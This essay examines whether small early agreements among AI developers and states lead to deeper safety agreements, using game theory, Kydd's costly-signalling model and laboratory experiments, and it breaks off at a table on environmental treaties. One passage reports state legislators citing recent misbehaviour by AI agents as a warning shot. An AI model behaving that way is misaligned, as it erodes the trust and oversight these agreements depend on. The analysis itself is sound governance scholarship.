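# Feedback loops in AI safety coordination: when early agreements lead to further ones

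## What does it mean for one agreement to make the next one easier?

Governments and companies that distrust one another usually begin with something smaller than the agreement they most need, such as a telephone line, an exchange of data or a pledge that requires little of them. Some of them hope that the small agreement will lead to a larger one. Scholars of arms control have argued for decades about whether it does, and the question has now come up again over artificial intelligence (AI).

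An early agreement is a first, usually limited commitment between rivals. It can be a treaty, a joint statement, a company pledge or a matched act of restraint. It starts a feedback loop when it raises or lowers the chances of the next agreement by changing the rivals' beliefs, their shared institutions or their domestic politics.

### Why developers race when they would prefer caution

The AI agreements at issue concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a small number of companies build. Some of their builders would like to go slower. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting a model to act as its makers intend) and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). More than 1,200 employees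 of leading AI companies had by then signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development. The signatories acknowledged that no lab could realistically slow down alone, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe how such a bind arises when coming first in a market pays more than coming second. If one company cuts spending on safety and security to move faster, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's worsens, which gives the others a reason to cut as well. Once all of them have done so, their relative positions are roughly unchanged, but each is building a riskier system. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they generally do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell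 and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers have made unsafe drugs expensive for the firms that sell them. Buyers of AI, by contrast, cannot easily judge how safe a model is, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought one.

States compete over AI for power as well as profit. Axios reported that American companies and officials fear that if only the US slows down, China will take the lead.

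### Two games

Game theorists have two standard models of this kind of situation. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) apply both to two rivals who can each race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system at least as proficient as the best humans in every cognitive domain) or hold back. In the tables, rival A's payoff comes first in each cell, and higher numbers mean better outcomes.

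The prisoner's dilemma:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here A does better by racing, whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. B reasons in the same way, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

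The stag hunt:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The name comes from a story by Rousseau, which *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) applies to relations between states. If all the hunters keep their posts, they trap a stag and eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the rest get nothing. Each side now does best by showing restraint if the other does (5 against 3), but still does best by racing if the other races (1 against 0). Both may therefore race because each fears that the other will. A hunter may worry that another misunderstands the situation, lacks self-control, or doubts someone else in the party. States also worry that a government content with the status quo may be replaced by one that is not.

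The effect of an early agreement depends a good deal on which game the rivals are playing. Let *p* be the probability that A puts on B's holding back. In the stag hunt, A can expect 5*p* from holding back and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so holding back is better once *p* exceeds one third. (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum care only about the order of the payoffs, so the exact threshold is only illustrative.) In the prisoner's dilemma, racing always has the higher expected payoff, even when A is certain that B will hold back. An early agreement that only makes A more confident in B's restraint can therefore end a stag-hunt race but not a prisoner's dilemma race. Ending the latter requires changing the payoffs, for instance through penalties or the prospect of many further rounds. Jervis points out that a prisoner's dilemma that the players expect to repeat indefinitely can be analysed much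 like a stag hunt, since each would give up the power to cheat if the others did.

The two cases also differ in their need for verification, which means checking that the other parties are keeping an agreement. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, agreements in coordination games need no monitoring once reached, because whoever breaks one loses by it. The stag hunt is close to this, although checks may still reassure a nervous partner. In a prisoner's dilemma, a party gains by cheating, so the others have little reason to rely on a promise they can't check.

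Which of the two games describes AI depends on whether a developer would rather win alone or have both sides hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma, as advocates of racing see it, and change three payoffs. They lower the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because racing makes catastrophe more likely, and that of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead in AI may not bring domination over everyone else. They raise the payoff of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation has benefits of its own. The fear of catastrophe does not change the game by itself, since with only the first change, racing still beats holding back whatever the rival does. A developer who expects victory to bring lasting dominance has no reason to accept the revised payoffs.

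Rivals may also face no dilemma. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players earn 2 points each per round if both develop unsafely and 1 point each if both develop safely, but unsafe development carries a risk of ruin that accumulates. Over a whole race, two safe players can expect 59 points each, and two unsafe players can expect 68 points each multiplied by their chance of escaping ruin. Mutual safety is therefore the better outcome only if the accumulated risk is above about 13 per cent. Rivals who believe the risk is lower than that have no reason to agree to develop safely.

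Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar dependence on danger in a model of two profit-seeking firms. Each firm chooses its speed of development from moment to moment, while safety advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds safety, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. When the danger is low, racing is stable, but lasting joint restraint from an even start is not. When the danger is high, pacing replaces racing as the stable pattern, and a leader that has got far enough ahead pauses until safety or its rival catches up. In a middle range both patterns are stable, and which one occurs can depend on what each firm expects of the other.

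In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) analyse states in a similar way, assuming that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. In the region they call Preemption, a race is the only stable outcome. This region is largest where the two states are nearly level. In the region they call Trust, both states prefer a mutual pause, but each fears being the only one to pause. An agreement that reassures helps most in the Trust region and in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, because elsewhere it is either too weak to stop the race or hardly necessary.

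The tables have limits. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, a 1983 article in the *American Political Science Review*, rejects both games as usually inadequate models of conflict between states and calls for better models of how parties enforce agreements without a world government. Askell and colleagues concede that real cooperation comes in degrees, and that a company may be unable to tell whether its rival has kept its word. The games are still useful for sorting cases, as long as one remembers that the same two rivals may be playing different games over different issues.

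### Feedback, or one thing after another

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, agree one year to send each other the results of their tests for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The next year they consider agreeing that neither will train a model above a certain size until both have better safeguards.

The exchange of results is a shallow agreement, one that requires little change in behaviour, because both companies already run the tests. Diplomats would call it a confidence-building measure, which reduces fear without limiting arms or capabilities. The joint limit would be a deep agreement because it would require large changes in behaviour.

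Even if Alder and Birch adopt the limit, the exchange may not have helped. An alarming accident in the meantime may have convinced both companies that racing was too dangerous, which would have moved them from one of the games described above into another. They would then have accepted the limit even without a year of shared test results.

An early agreement therefore has positive feedback if it raises the chance or the strength of a later one, compared with what would have happened without it, and negative feedback if it lowers either. If the limit had a 20 per cent chance without the exchange and has a 35 per cent chance with it, the feedback is positive, even if the companies never agree on a limit. If the chance is 20 per cent either way, the exchange did not make the limit more likely, even if a limit follows. Cause is hard to prove in real cases because nobody can observe what would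 have happened without the early agreement, such as what Alder and Birch would have done if they had not shared results. An early agreement can also affect chance and strength in opposite directions. The exchange might make a limit more likely but also laxer, which would be positive feedback on chance and negative feedback on strength.

A shallow agreement that works may not show that a deep one will. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing AI models, treats the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt and capability races as a prisoner's dilemma. If that is right, Birch may be a reliable partner in sharing test results, where it gains nothing by cheating, but unreliable under a limit, where cheating would benefit it.

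### How an early agreement can help the next one

Jervis holds that two sides are more likely to cooperate when they gain more from cooperating, gain less from exploiting each other, lose less if exploited, lose more if neither cooperates, or have more reason to expect cooperation from each other. An early agreement can bring about any of these changes, and it can do so in at least six ways.

When people say that one agreement makes the next easier, they usually mean that the partners learn about each other. Each month that Birch sends complete and unflattering results, Alder gets some evidence about what sort of company Birch is. The strength of that evidence depends on how much Birch stands to lose by being candid, a relationship that formal models of trust make precise. Askell and colleagues expect trust to build on itself, since a company that visibly comes to trust another gives the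 other a reason to trust it in return.

The exchange also leaves behind a standing committee, a secure route for data, and perhaps inspectors who know how to read the other side's tests, all of which a joint limit would need. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) builds a whole strategy on this kind of preparation. It proposes that the world first set up the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping dangerous AI development, which it calls an Off Switch, and use it for a halt later. Much of the plan's appeal is that someone who does not yet want a halt can still support the switch.

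Agreements also create domestic supporters. Alder's testing staff gain a budget and a reason to argue for the next step. Politicians who have backed a law may return to the subject, as the sponsors of American state laws on frontier AI did in September 2026. Their *Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) describes recent misbehaviour by AI agents as a warning shot.

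An early agreement leaves less to argue about in the next one, because it sets a precedent and provides text to reuse. Once Alder and Birch have settled what counts as a test for dangerous capabilities, they can copy the definition into the next document, and neither can easily claim that companies like theirs never make such agreements. The next step also costs less, because a company that already runs a secure reporting system can add a report on its training runs without building a system from scratch.

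The first agreement also puts pressure on outsiders to join. A third company, Cedar, now has to explain to customers and legislators why it shares nothing. If Cedar joins, Alder and Birch have less to fear from a limit, because Cedar is no longer outside the agreement and free to overtake them while they hold back.

### How it can make the next one harder

The same exchange of test results might instead lead to complacency. Legislators who hear that the companies are sharing data may conclude that someone is already dealing with the problem, and drop a bill that would have imposed a limit. When a weak measure reduces support for a stronger one, the effect is usually called crowding out.

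Weak terms can also become hard to change. Alder and Birch have by now built their procedures around a definition of danger that suits their current products, and anyone who proposes a stricter one is reopening a settled bargain. The two may also disagree about what should replace it. The Center on Long-Term Risk observes that when several possible agreements would each be better than none but favour different parties, repeated dealings give each party a reason to hold out for the version it likes best.

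An exchange that benefits only one side can make the next agreement harder in another way. If Birch is behind, it may learn from Alder's results which methods work, and catch up. Roussel and colleagues find that the temptation to cut corners is strongest when rivals are nearly level, so an exchange that closes the gap could make it harder to agree on the limit. Alder may report only on models it has already released. Fudenberg and Koh show that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that stops cooperating can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

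A broken promise can leave the two companies further from agreeing on a limit than if they had promised nothing. When Alder discovers that Birch withheld a bad result, it has new evidence against Birch. The cycle that Askell and colleagues describe then runs in reverse, as each company's visible loss of trust gives the other a reason to trust it less. This may happen without a real breach. In Jervis' account of the stag hunt, a hunter who merely voices a suspicion makes the others more afraid that he will leave his post, and so more likely to leave theirs.

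## Why begin with a small agreement when a large one is needed?

Alder and Birch could agree on the joint limit at once if each knew the other was playing a stag hunt, a game in which nobody wants to break an agreement that the others keep. Neither knows this, and asking would not help, because a company that intends to cheat would give the same reassuring answer as one that does not. A small agreement lets each company see what the other does before much depends on it.

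The standard account of how this works comes from the political scientist Andrew Kydd. Most analyses of cooperation between states start from the prisoner's dilemma, as Slantchev (2006) points out in a review of Kydd's later book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) instead leaves each side unsure which game the other is playing. Trustworthy players can then reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. They do this with costly signals, which are acts of restraint that an untrustworthy party would lose too much by imitating. A state might reduce its arsenal, pass up an easy chance to expand, or join an institution that limits its freedom to act.

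### Two types of player and two rounds

In the model, a trustworthy player prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a partner who cooperates, and an untrustworthy player prefers the reverse. Players know their own type but not their partner's. Trust, written *t*, is the probability a player assigns to their partner being trustworthy.

The game has two rounds. In each, both players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting means either exploiting the partner or guarding against being exploited. The players see the result of the first round before they choose again. The first-round payoffs are the second-round payoffs multiplied by α, so if α is 0.2, the first round matters a fifth as much. For Alder and Birch, the first round could be the exchange of test results and the second the joint limit.

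Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested the model in a laboratory with these second-round payoffs, in dollars:

| | Trustworthy player | Untrustworthy player |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 0.67 |
| Player defects, partner cooperates | 0.67 | 1 |
| Both defect | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Player cooperates, partner defects | 0 | 0 |

The two columns differ only in that the 1 and the 0.67 have changed places. Being exploited is equally bad for both types.

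Suppose first that there is only one round. An untrustworthy player always defects. A trustworthy player who cooperates gets 1 if the partner is trustworthy and also cooperates, and 0 otherwise, so the expected payoff is *t*, the probability that the partner is trustworthy. Defecting gives 2/3 with probability *t* and 1/3 with probability 1 − *t*, for an expected payoff of (1 + *t*)/3. Cooperating is therefore at least as good when *t* is at least 1/2. If two trustworthy players each think there is a one-third chance that the other is trustworthy, both will defect and get 1/3 each, when they could have had 1 each by cooperating.

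### Too cheap and too dear

A first round can help such a pair if trustworthy players cooperate in it and untrustworthy players defect, because each player then learns the other's type. In the second round, two trustworthy players cooperate, and all other pairs defect. This is stable only if neither type can gain by acting like the other.

An untrustworthy player can pretend to be trustworthy by cooperating in the first round. It then loses α/3 whatever its partner does (it gets two thirds instead of 1 if the partner cooperates and 0 instead of one third if not, all multiplied by α). If the partner is trustworthy, which has probability *t*, the partner will cooperate in the second round and the pretender can collect 1 instead of one third. The expected gain is therefore 2*t*/3, so pretending is not worth it as long as α/3 is at least 2*t*/3, that is, α ≥ 2*t*.

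If the trustworthy player cooperates in the first round, it gains α/3 if the partner is trustworthy and loses α/3 if not. When *t* is below 1/2, the expected loss is α(1 − 2*t*)/3. Cooperating also gives the player a chance *t* of mutual cooperation in the second round, which is worth 1 instead of 1/3, so the expected gain in that round is again 2*t*/3. Cooperating in the first round is therefore worthwhile as long as α(1 − 2*t*) is no more than 2*t*.

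Together the two conditions give the range of first steps that separate the types when *t* is below 1/2:

2*t* ≤ α ≤ 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*)

With trust at one third, the range for α runs from 0.67 to 2. If α is only 0.2, an untrustworthy player gives up 0.07 by pretending to be trustworthy and can expect to gain 0.22 in the second round. Untrustworthy players will therefore often cooperate, so a partner learns little from seeing them do it. If α is 3, a trustworthy player faces an expected loss of 0.33 for the same expected gain of 0.22, and won't cooperate. If α is 1, pretending would require an untrustworthy player to give up 0.33, which is more than the expected gain, while a trustworthy player's expected loss is only 0.11, which is less than the gain.

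Bayes' rule determines how much a partner learns from an imperfect signal. If trustworthy players always cooperate in the first round and untrustworthy ones do so with probability *q*, then seeing cooperation changes trust from its initial level *t* to *t*/(*t* + (1 − *t*)*q*). Starting from one third, trust rises to 1 if untrustworthy players never cooperate in the first round, rises to one half if they cooperate half the time, and stays at one third if they always cooperate. A partner needs trust of at least one half to cooperate in the second round.

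Exchanging test results may do little to help Alder and Birch agree on the limit. Both companies already run the tests, so one that intended to cheat on the limit could join the exchange and give up almost nothing. To learn about each other's intentions, they would need a first step that a company planning to cheat would be reluctant to take, such as letting the other's staff inspect its unreleased models.

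The range also depends heavily on how much trust there is to begin with:

| Trust (*t*) | Smallest first step that separates the types | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 4 |

When rivals trust each other less, the first step must be smaller, and the range of sizes that will work is much narrower. With trust at 0.1, the first step must be worth between 20 and 25 per cent of the second.

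When *t* is 1/2 or more, the upper limit disappears, because a trustworthy player would cooperate in the second round even without a test. The large step no longer depends on the small one, but the small one can still protect the players. If α is below 2*t*, untrustworthy players cooperate in the first round and then exploit their partners in the second, whereas a first step with higher stakes would have exposed them.

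The model shows that reassurance can happen, but not that it will. Defecting in both rounds is also stable at every level of trust and every α, because neither player gains by cooperating with a partner who is sure to defect. Yoder and Haynes, following Kydd, set this outcome aside, arguing that sufficiently trusting players are unlikely to settle on it when a more profitable one is available.

### Can real rivals find the right first step?

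Offensive realists, a school of international relations theorists, doubt that small first steps can build trust between states. They hold that states can almost never be confident about each other's intentions, so each must assume the worst to be safe. Their objection to theories of reassurance is what Yoder and Haynes call a "Goldilocks problem". A fearful state will not make a gesture risky enough to prove its good intentions, because doing so would leave it exposed. If it makes a safer gesture, that proves little, because an aggressor will make the same gesture and wait for a better moment to strike. Offensive realists think that gestures both safe enough to make and risky enough to be convincing seldom exist in practice.

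Kydd replies that there is always a middle ground, a level of stakes that attracts trustworthy players and puts off untrustworthy ones. Both types lose equally from being exploited, but only the untrustworthy type also gives up something by not exploiting others, so the trustworthy type is more willing to cooperate at any given stakes. In the worked example, 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*) is larger than 2*t* for every *t* between 0 and 1/2. Kydd's 2005 book concludes that security-seeking states can come to cooperate fully "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with".

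The reply is logically sound, but the table suggests that the realists still have a practical objection. At *t* = 0.05, the largest workable first step is only about a tenth bigger than the smallest. Governments do not measure the importance of a treaty that precisely, and two governments would have to agree on the measurement. Each would also have to know roughly how much the other trusts it.

A player can avoid this difficulty by choosing a step that the partner can't exploit. The upper limit on α comes entirely from the trustworthy player's loss when the partner defects. If the first-round payoff does not depend on what the partner does, that loss disappears, and the step can be as large as the player likes. According to Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*, Roseanne McManus and her coauthors similarly argue that domestic policy changes often build more trust between rival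 countries than arms reductions do, because domestic changes can reveal something about a state's intentions without opening it to exploitation. But a domestic policy is evidence of foreign intentions only if the two tend to go together. An AI company that spends heavily on protecting its models from theft benefits whatever its rivals do, but a rival might reasonably wonder whether this shows a concern for safety or for trade secrets.

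Reassurance is harder when power shifts, because a player who expects to be stronger in the second round has more to gain by behaving well in the first. In the basic model, exploiting a partner later is worth the same to everyone as exploiting one now, apart from the factor α. Suppose instead that an untrustworthy player will have pulled ahead by the second round, so that exploitation then is worth 1.5 to that player rather than 1. The expected reward for pretending rises from 2*t*/3 to 3.5*t*/3, and the smallest first step that deters pretence rises from 2*t* to 3.5*t*. With trust at one third, the range of workable first steps shrinks to between 1.17 and 2. With trust at 0.1, the step would have to be above 0.35 to deter a pretender and below 0.25 for a trustworthy player to accept it, so no first step works.

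That simple extension of the worked example assumes that only exploitation becomes more valuable. If mutual cooperation in the second round gains value at the same rate, both limits rise together and the range stays open. Yoder and Haynes accept that shifting power makes credible signals harder to send, but they report that reassurance is still possible in theory in more elaborate models, including their own. For AI, how much early behaviour reveals depends on what the players expect a lead to bring. A developer who thinks the winner will gain lasting dominance is in the position of the player with the larger prize, so a partner can learn less from that developer's early good behaviour.

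### What happened when people played the game

Yoder and Haynes ran Kydd's game with 321 subjects, almost all undergraduates, at Purdue University. The 18 sessions, each of 24 to 43 games, produced 8,046 observations. For each game, the computer paired subjects at random and gave each a type. The chance that a player was trustworthy was set at one third, one half or two thirds, and both players were told the figure. The first-round stakes were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2 times those of the second. Between the two rounds, each player saw what the partner had done, guessed the partner's type (earning 50 cents if right) and reported how confident they were in the guess.

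The experimenters deliberately chose conditions favorable to the theory. In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, the model predicts that every pair of trustworthy players will end up cooperating.

The results followed the predicted pattern but at a much lower level. Trustworthy pairs cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate, and less often when they were very low or very high. The reasons also matched the theory. Untrustworthy players cooperated fairly often in the first round when little was at stake, but much less once α rose from 0.2 to 0.4. Trustworthy players cooperated at a steady rate up to 0.6 and noticeably less after that. As a result, trustworthy players sent fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative signals at α = 0.2 but nearly 85 per cent at α = 2. They made up between a third and two thirds of the players, depending on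 the condition, so a cooperative signal at α = 0.2 was only slightly informative. Subjects seem to have understood this, because seeing a partner cooperate raised their trust more when the stakes had been higher.

However, even at the best stakes, only a little over 40 per cent of trustworthy pairs cooperated in the second round across all levels of trust. With high initial trust, the best figure was 54 per cent. With low initial trust, between 60 and 80 per cent of trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate even at intermediate stakes, although both players wanted the same outcome and had a reasonable chance to find that out.

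Some of this caution lowered players' expected earnings. Yoder and Haynes used the other subjects' actual behaviour to work out when a trustworthy player would have earned more by cooperating in the first round. In those conditions, trustworthy players still defected 43.4 per cent of the time. With high trust and α = 0.6, for example, cooperating in the first round brought an expected 91 cents, compared with 65 cents for defecting.

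Risk aversion may partly explain why some trustworthy players defected in the first round even in conditions where cooperating made sense, but their stated beliefs suggest pessimism too. When they saw their partner cooperate, these players raised their trust by 0.189 on average, compared with 0.254 for trustworthy players who had cooperated. They also guessed their partner's type correctly less often, 65 per cent of the time against 79 per cent.

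The results partly support both sides. They support Kydd on the mechanism, since costlier signals were more honest, people believed them more, and moderate stakes worked best. They do not support the claim that reassurance can succeed however low trust is at the start, at least as a description of what people do. The model itself implies that the workable range narrows as trust falls, so the finding undermines the optimism drawn from the mathematics more than the mathematics itself. The realists were right that many players would assume the worst, but wrong that the situation forces everyone to, since plenty of subjects in the same position took the risk. Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism fails as an account of rational states but may describe how some people behave, because of psychology, institutions and national culture.

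The shortfall also makes a rival's behaviour harder to interpret. Many trustworthy players defected in the first round, and most low-trust pairs of them ended badly. A rival's refusal to take a first step is therefore weak evidence that it would have cheated on a later one. Charles Osgood's theory of unilateral initiatives makes some allowance for this, because it holds that one side should keep making small concessions for a while even if the other does not respond at once.

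### The value of rounds still to come

So far the untrustworthy player has behaved well only in order to cheat later, but further rounds can give it a reason to keep cooperating. Suppose that two untrustworthy players with the payoffs above play repeatedly at constant stakes, and that each cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. A player who cheats gains one third once (1 instead of two thirds) and loses one third in every later round (one third instead of two thirds). Cheating therefore brings no net gain if the players expect, on average, at least one more round. If δ is the probability that each round is followed by another, the expected number of further rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so this condition holds when δ is at least 1/2.

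Cooperation of this kind does not require trust in Kydd's sense. Each player knows that the other would like to cheat, and relies on the other's interest in future rounds. This gives another reason to begin small. If the stakes are due to rise, a player who cheats now loses later rounds that are worth more than the current one. This deterrent weakens as the largest round approaches, because there is less to lose afterwards. It would be of little help to rivals who expect a single contest to decide the outcome in AI.

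If everyone knows which round is the last, nobody has a reason to cooperate in it. Nobody then has a reason to cooperate in the round before it in the hope of being rewarded, and so on back to the start. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction, and it implies that nobody should cooperate at all. People do not seem to follow it all the way. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) combined an analysis of earlier experiments with a new one and found that the details of the repeated game significantly affected how much people cooperated at the outset.

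In *Building rational cooperation*, Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) used the shortest possible repeated game, one with two rounds, to study how the stakes should be divided between rounds. In each round, a player could either "pull" *x* points or "push" 3*x* points to the partner. If both pushed, each got 3*x*, and if both pulled, each got *x*. A player who pulled while the partner pushed got 4*x*, and the partner got nothing. In money terms, this is a prisoner's dilemma. The values of *x* in the two rounds added up to 10, and the experimenters varied the split from everything in the first round to everything in the second. At the University of Wisconsin, 110 undergraduates each played 20 of these two-round games, never meeting the same partner twice, for a total of 1,100 games.

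As the second round's share of the stakes rose from nothing to nine tenths, first-round cooperation rose from 13 per cent to 78 per cent. Second-round cooperation fell from 38 per cent when that share was a tenth to 8 per cent when it was nine tenths. A very small first round therefore produced a lot of early cooperation that did not last.

Total earnings were highest when the stakes were split between the two rounds. A pair could earn between 20 and 60 points. Pairs averaged 25.4 with everything in the first round, 24.2 with everything in the second, and 32.7 with six tenths in the second. The best second round is estimated to be one and a half to two times as large as the first. In Kydd's terms, that is an α between a half and two thirds, and Yoder and Haynes' trustworthy pairs also did best at 0.6. The similarity may be partly luck, since the two games have different payoffs and the two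 studies measured different things, but both results are evidence against a token first step.

The benefit was modest. An even split brought 31.2 points, only 1.5 fewer than the best division, and even the best division achieved less than a third of what full cooperation would have added. With prisoner's dilemma payoffs and no third round to come, mutual cooperation in the first round was also usually followed by defection in the second. In games with something at stake in both rounds, both players cooperated in the first round 232 times. Both cooperated again in only 26 of those games, while both defected in 127 and one exploited the other in 79.

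Players who can set the stakes themselves may do better. In *Building rational cooperation on their own*, a follow-up study, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2019) let players choose how to divide the stakes between rounds. As the players gained experience, they moved towards starting small, which raised their earnings by more than the same division did when the experimenters imposed it. This may be because agreeing to a cautious start is a sign of wanting to go further.

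### Raising the stakes in a group

Agreements often have more than two parties and can have more than two steps. In *One Step at a Time*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2020) put 256 people, mostly students, into 64 groups of four at Renmin University in Beijing. In each period, every member had 20 points and chose whether to give a fixed number of them, the stake, to a common project. If all four gave, each got back twice the stake. If anyone gave nothing, those who had given lost their stake. Members could not talk to each other and did not know the future stakes, and after a failure they did not learn how many had given nothing.

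This is a stag hunt with four hunters. Giving is worthwhile only if a member thinks there is at least a 50 per cent chance that the other three will all give. If the three decide independently, each must be about 79 per cent likely to give, because 0.79 cubed is roughly 0.5.

The groups played twelve periods, and in the last six all of them faced the same high stake, usually 14 points. In the first six, 18 groups faced that same high stake, 18 faced a stake of 2, and 18 faced a stake that rose from 2 to 12 in steps of 2.

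In the final period, 11 of the 18 groups that had climbed slowly succeeded (61 per cent), compared with 6 of those that had jumped (33 per cent) and 3 of those that had started high (17 per cent). Climbing slowly was clearly better than starting high. Its advantage over jumping was less certain because there were so few groups, and the difference in average success over the last six periods fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

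The groups that jumped show that a good start isn't enough. Through the first six periods, about 70 per cent of them succeeded, about the same as the groups that were climbing. When the stake went from 2 to 14, their success rate fell by 40 percentage points, although the share of members who gave fell by only about 15 points, because one nervous member in four was enough to make a group fail. Failure then tended to last. Groups that failed in one period succeeded in the next less than a fifth of the time, while groups that succeeded almost always did so again at the same stake.

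Ye and colleagues attribute this to what members learn. Success at 10 points is good evidence that a group will succeed at 12, but success at 2 is only weak evidence that it will succeed at 14. In a smaller experiment with 24 people, they asked subjects what they expected of the others. They found that people acted on those expectations and revised them after each result. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, because people may adjust their stated beliefs to match what they have already decided to do.

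If the explanation is right, Alder and Birch are planning a large step, from exchanging test results to limiting training. After a year of smooth exchanges, each would know that the other can manage an exchange, but not much about whether it could manage a limit on training. They would learn more from steps in between, such as advance notice of large training runs or a short joint pause.

The confidence that members gained did not last when they changed groups. After the twelve periods, the researchers reshuffled everyone into new groups at the high stake. Members of the groups that had built up to that stake slowly were more likely than the others to give in the first period (86 per cent against 74 per cent). But their new partners had had different experiences, many of the new groups failed, and the difference was gone by the next period. People who make a successful agreement seem to learn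 mostly about the partners they made it with.

The result also depends on the game. In a stag hunt nobody profits from a partner's loss, so a long run of success is good evidence that partners will keep cooperating. Andreoni and Samuelson's players could profit from a partner's loss, and their early cooperation mostly collapsed. Experiments therefore give good support for gradual steps when the obstacle is fear that a partner won't cooperate, but much weaker support when players are tempted to exploit each other.

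### How far students can stand for states

All these experiments used mainly students, who played for small sums. Yoder and Haynes argue that if officials reason about strategy better than undergraduates do, they should follow the model's logic at least as closely, so the finding that intermediate stakes work best probably applies to them too. On the same assumption, the other main finding, the students' pessimism, might not carry over, because officials might come closer to the high rates of cooperation that the model predicts.

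It is uncertain whether officials are more rational. In an earlier comparison that Yoder and Haynes cite, military officers differed from students in their choices, in how much information they gathered and in how they responded to uncertainty. But the participants were responding to realistic scenarios, where officers' training and habits would matter more than in an abstract game with stated payoffs. The Purdue students' behaviour changed little over a session, which suggests they understood the game from early on.

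The differences in the situation may matter more than the differences between the people. The Purdue subjects knew exactly how likely their partner was to be trustworthy, what was at stake, and what the partner had done, while governments and companies have to guess at all three. A subject who misjudged a partner lost less than a few dollars and met a new one minutes later, but a government that misjudges a rival may not get another chance. Both differences give real rivals reason to be more cautious than the students were.

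Other differences favour the real rivals. Most of the subjects had no way to talk to their partner, inspect anything, or write down what would count as cheating. States and companies can do all of these, and can also design the first step together. Their leaders also seldom decide alone in a few seconds. But governments change, so a partner who has learned to trust one administration may soon be dealing with another.

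## Is it better to begin with a few willing members or with everyone?

Most international agreements have far more than two parties, so their founders have to decide whom to invite as well as what to ask for. A few enthusiastic states can agree on strict terms, but their agreement will leave out most of the states causing the problem. Opening the treaty to everyone can bring all of those states in, but only on terms that the reluctant ones will accept.

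In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argue for starting small. They call an agreement inclusive if it begins with nearly all the states its designers eventually hope to include. A sequential agreement begins with a much smaller group and adds members over time. Their argument for building agreements sequentially is based on how members vote.

### How the founders fix the terms

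In their example, 31 states differ in how much cooperation they want. State 1 wants the most and state 31 the least. The treaty sets a single level for all its members, who can change it by a two-thirds vote.

If all 31 states join at once, the treaty begins near the level that state 16 wants, because as many states want more than that as want less. Suppose every state then comes to favour more cooperation. Making the treaty stricter takes 21 votes, so it can go only as far as state 21, the twenty-first most willing, will accept.

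Suppose, for example, that state 1 wants every member to cut pollution by 31 per cent, state 2 by 30 per cent, and so on down to state 31, which wants 1 per cent. The inclusive treaty starts with a 16 per cent cut, and each state's preferred cut then rises by one percentage point a year for ten years. The treaty does not change for the first five years, because state 21 wants no more than 16 per cent. By the tenth year, state 21 wants 21 per cent and the treaty requires that much, although the middle state now wants 26 per cent.

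If the seven most willing states begin alone, they adopt 28 per cent, the level that the middle one, state 4, wants. Over the same ten years they admit the others in order of willingness, two or three a year. Many of the newcomers would prefer a laxer treaty, but relaxing it also takes two thirds of the votes, and they never have that many. Once all 31 are in, 17 want less than 28 per cent and 13 want more, so neither side can change the treaty.

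| | At the start | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive treaty | 31 members, 16% cut | 31 members, 21% cut |
| Sequential treaty | 7 members, 28% cut | 31 members, 28% cut |

The two-thirds rule makes a treaty's existing terms hard to change. If the treaty began with everyone and its terms are weak, members who want stronger ones will struggle to get them. The same rule helps a treaty that began with a few willing members keep its strong terms when later members want to weaken them.

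However, the latecomers have to want to join. By the tenth year, state 31 would like a cut of 11 per cent, and it will accept 28 per cent only if members get a benefit that outsiders do not. If the founders instead wait until each state wants a 28 per cent cut without such a benefit, only 14 states will have joined by the tenth year.

### Twenty environmental treaties

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom tested the idea on twenty environmental treaties, scoring each for depth.

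| | Inclusive | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
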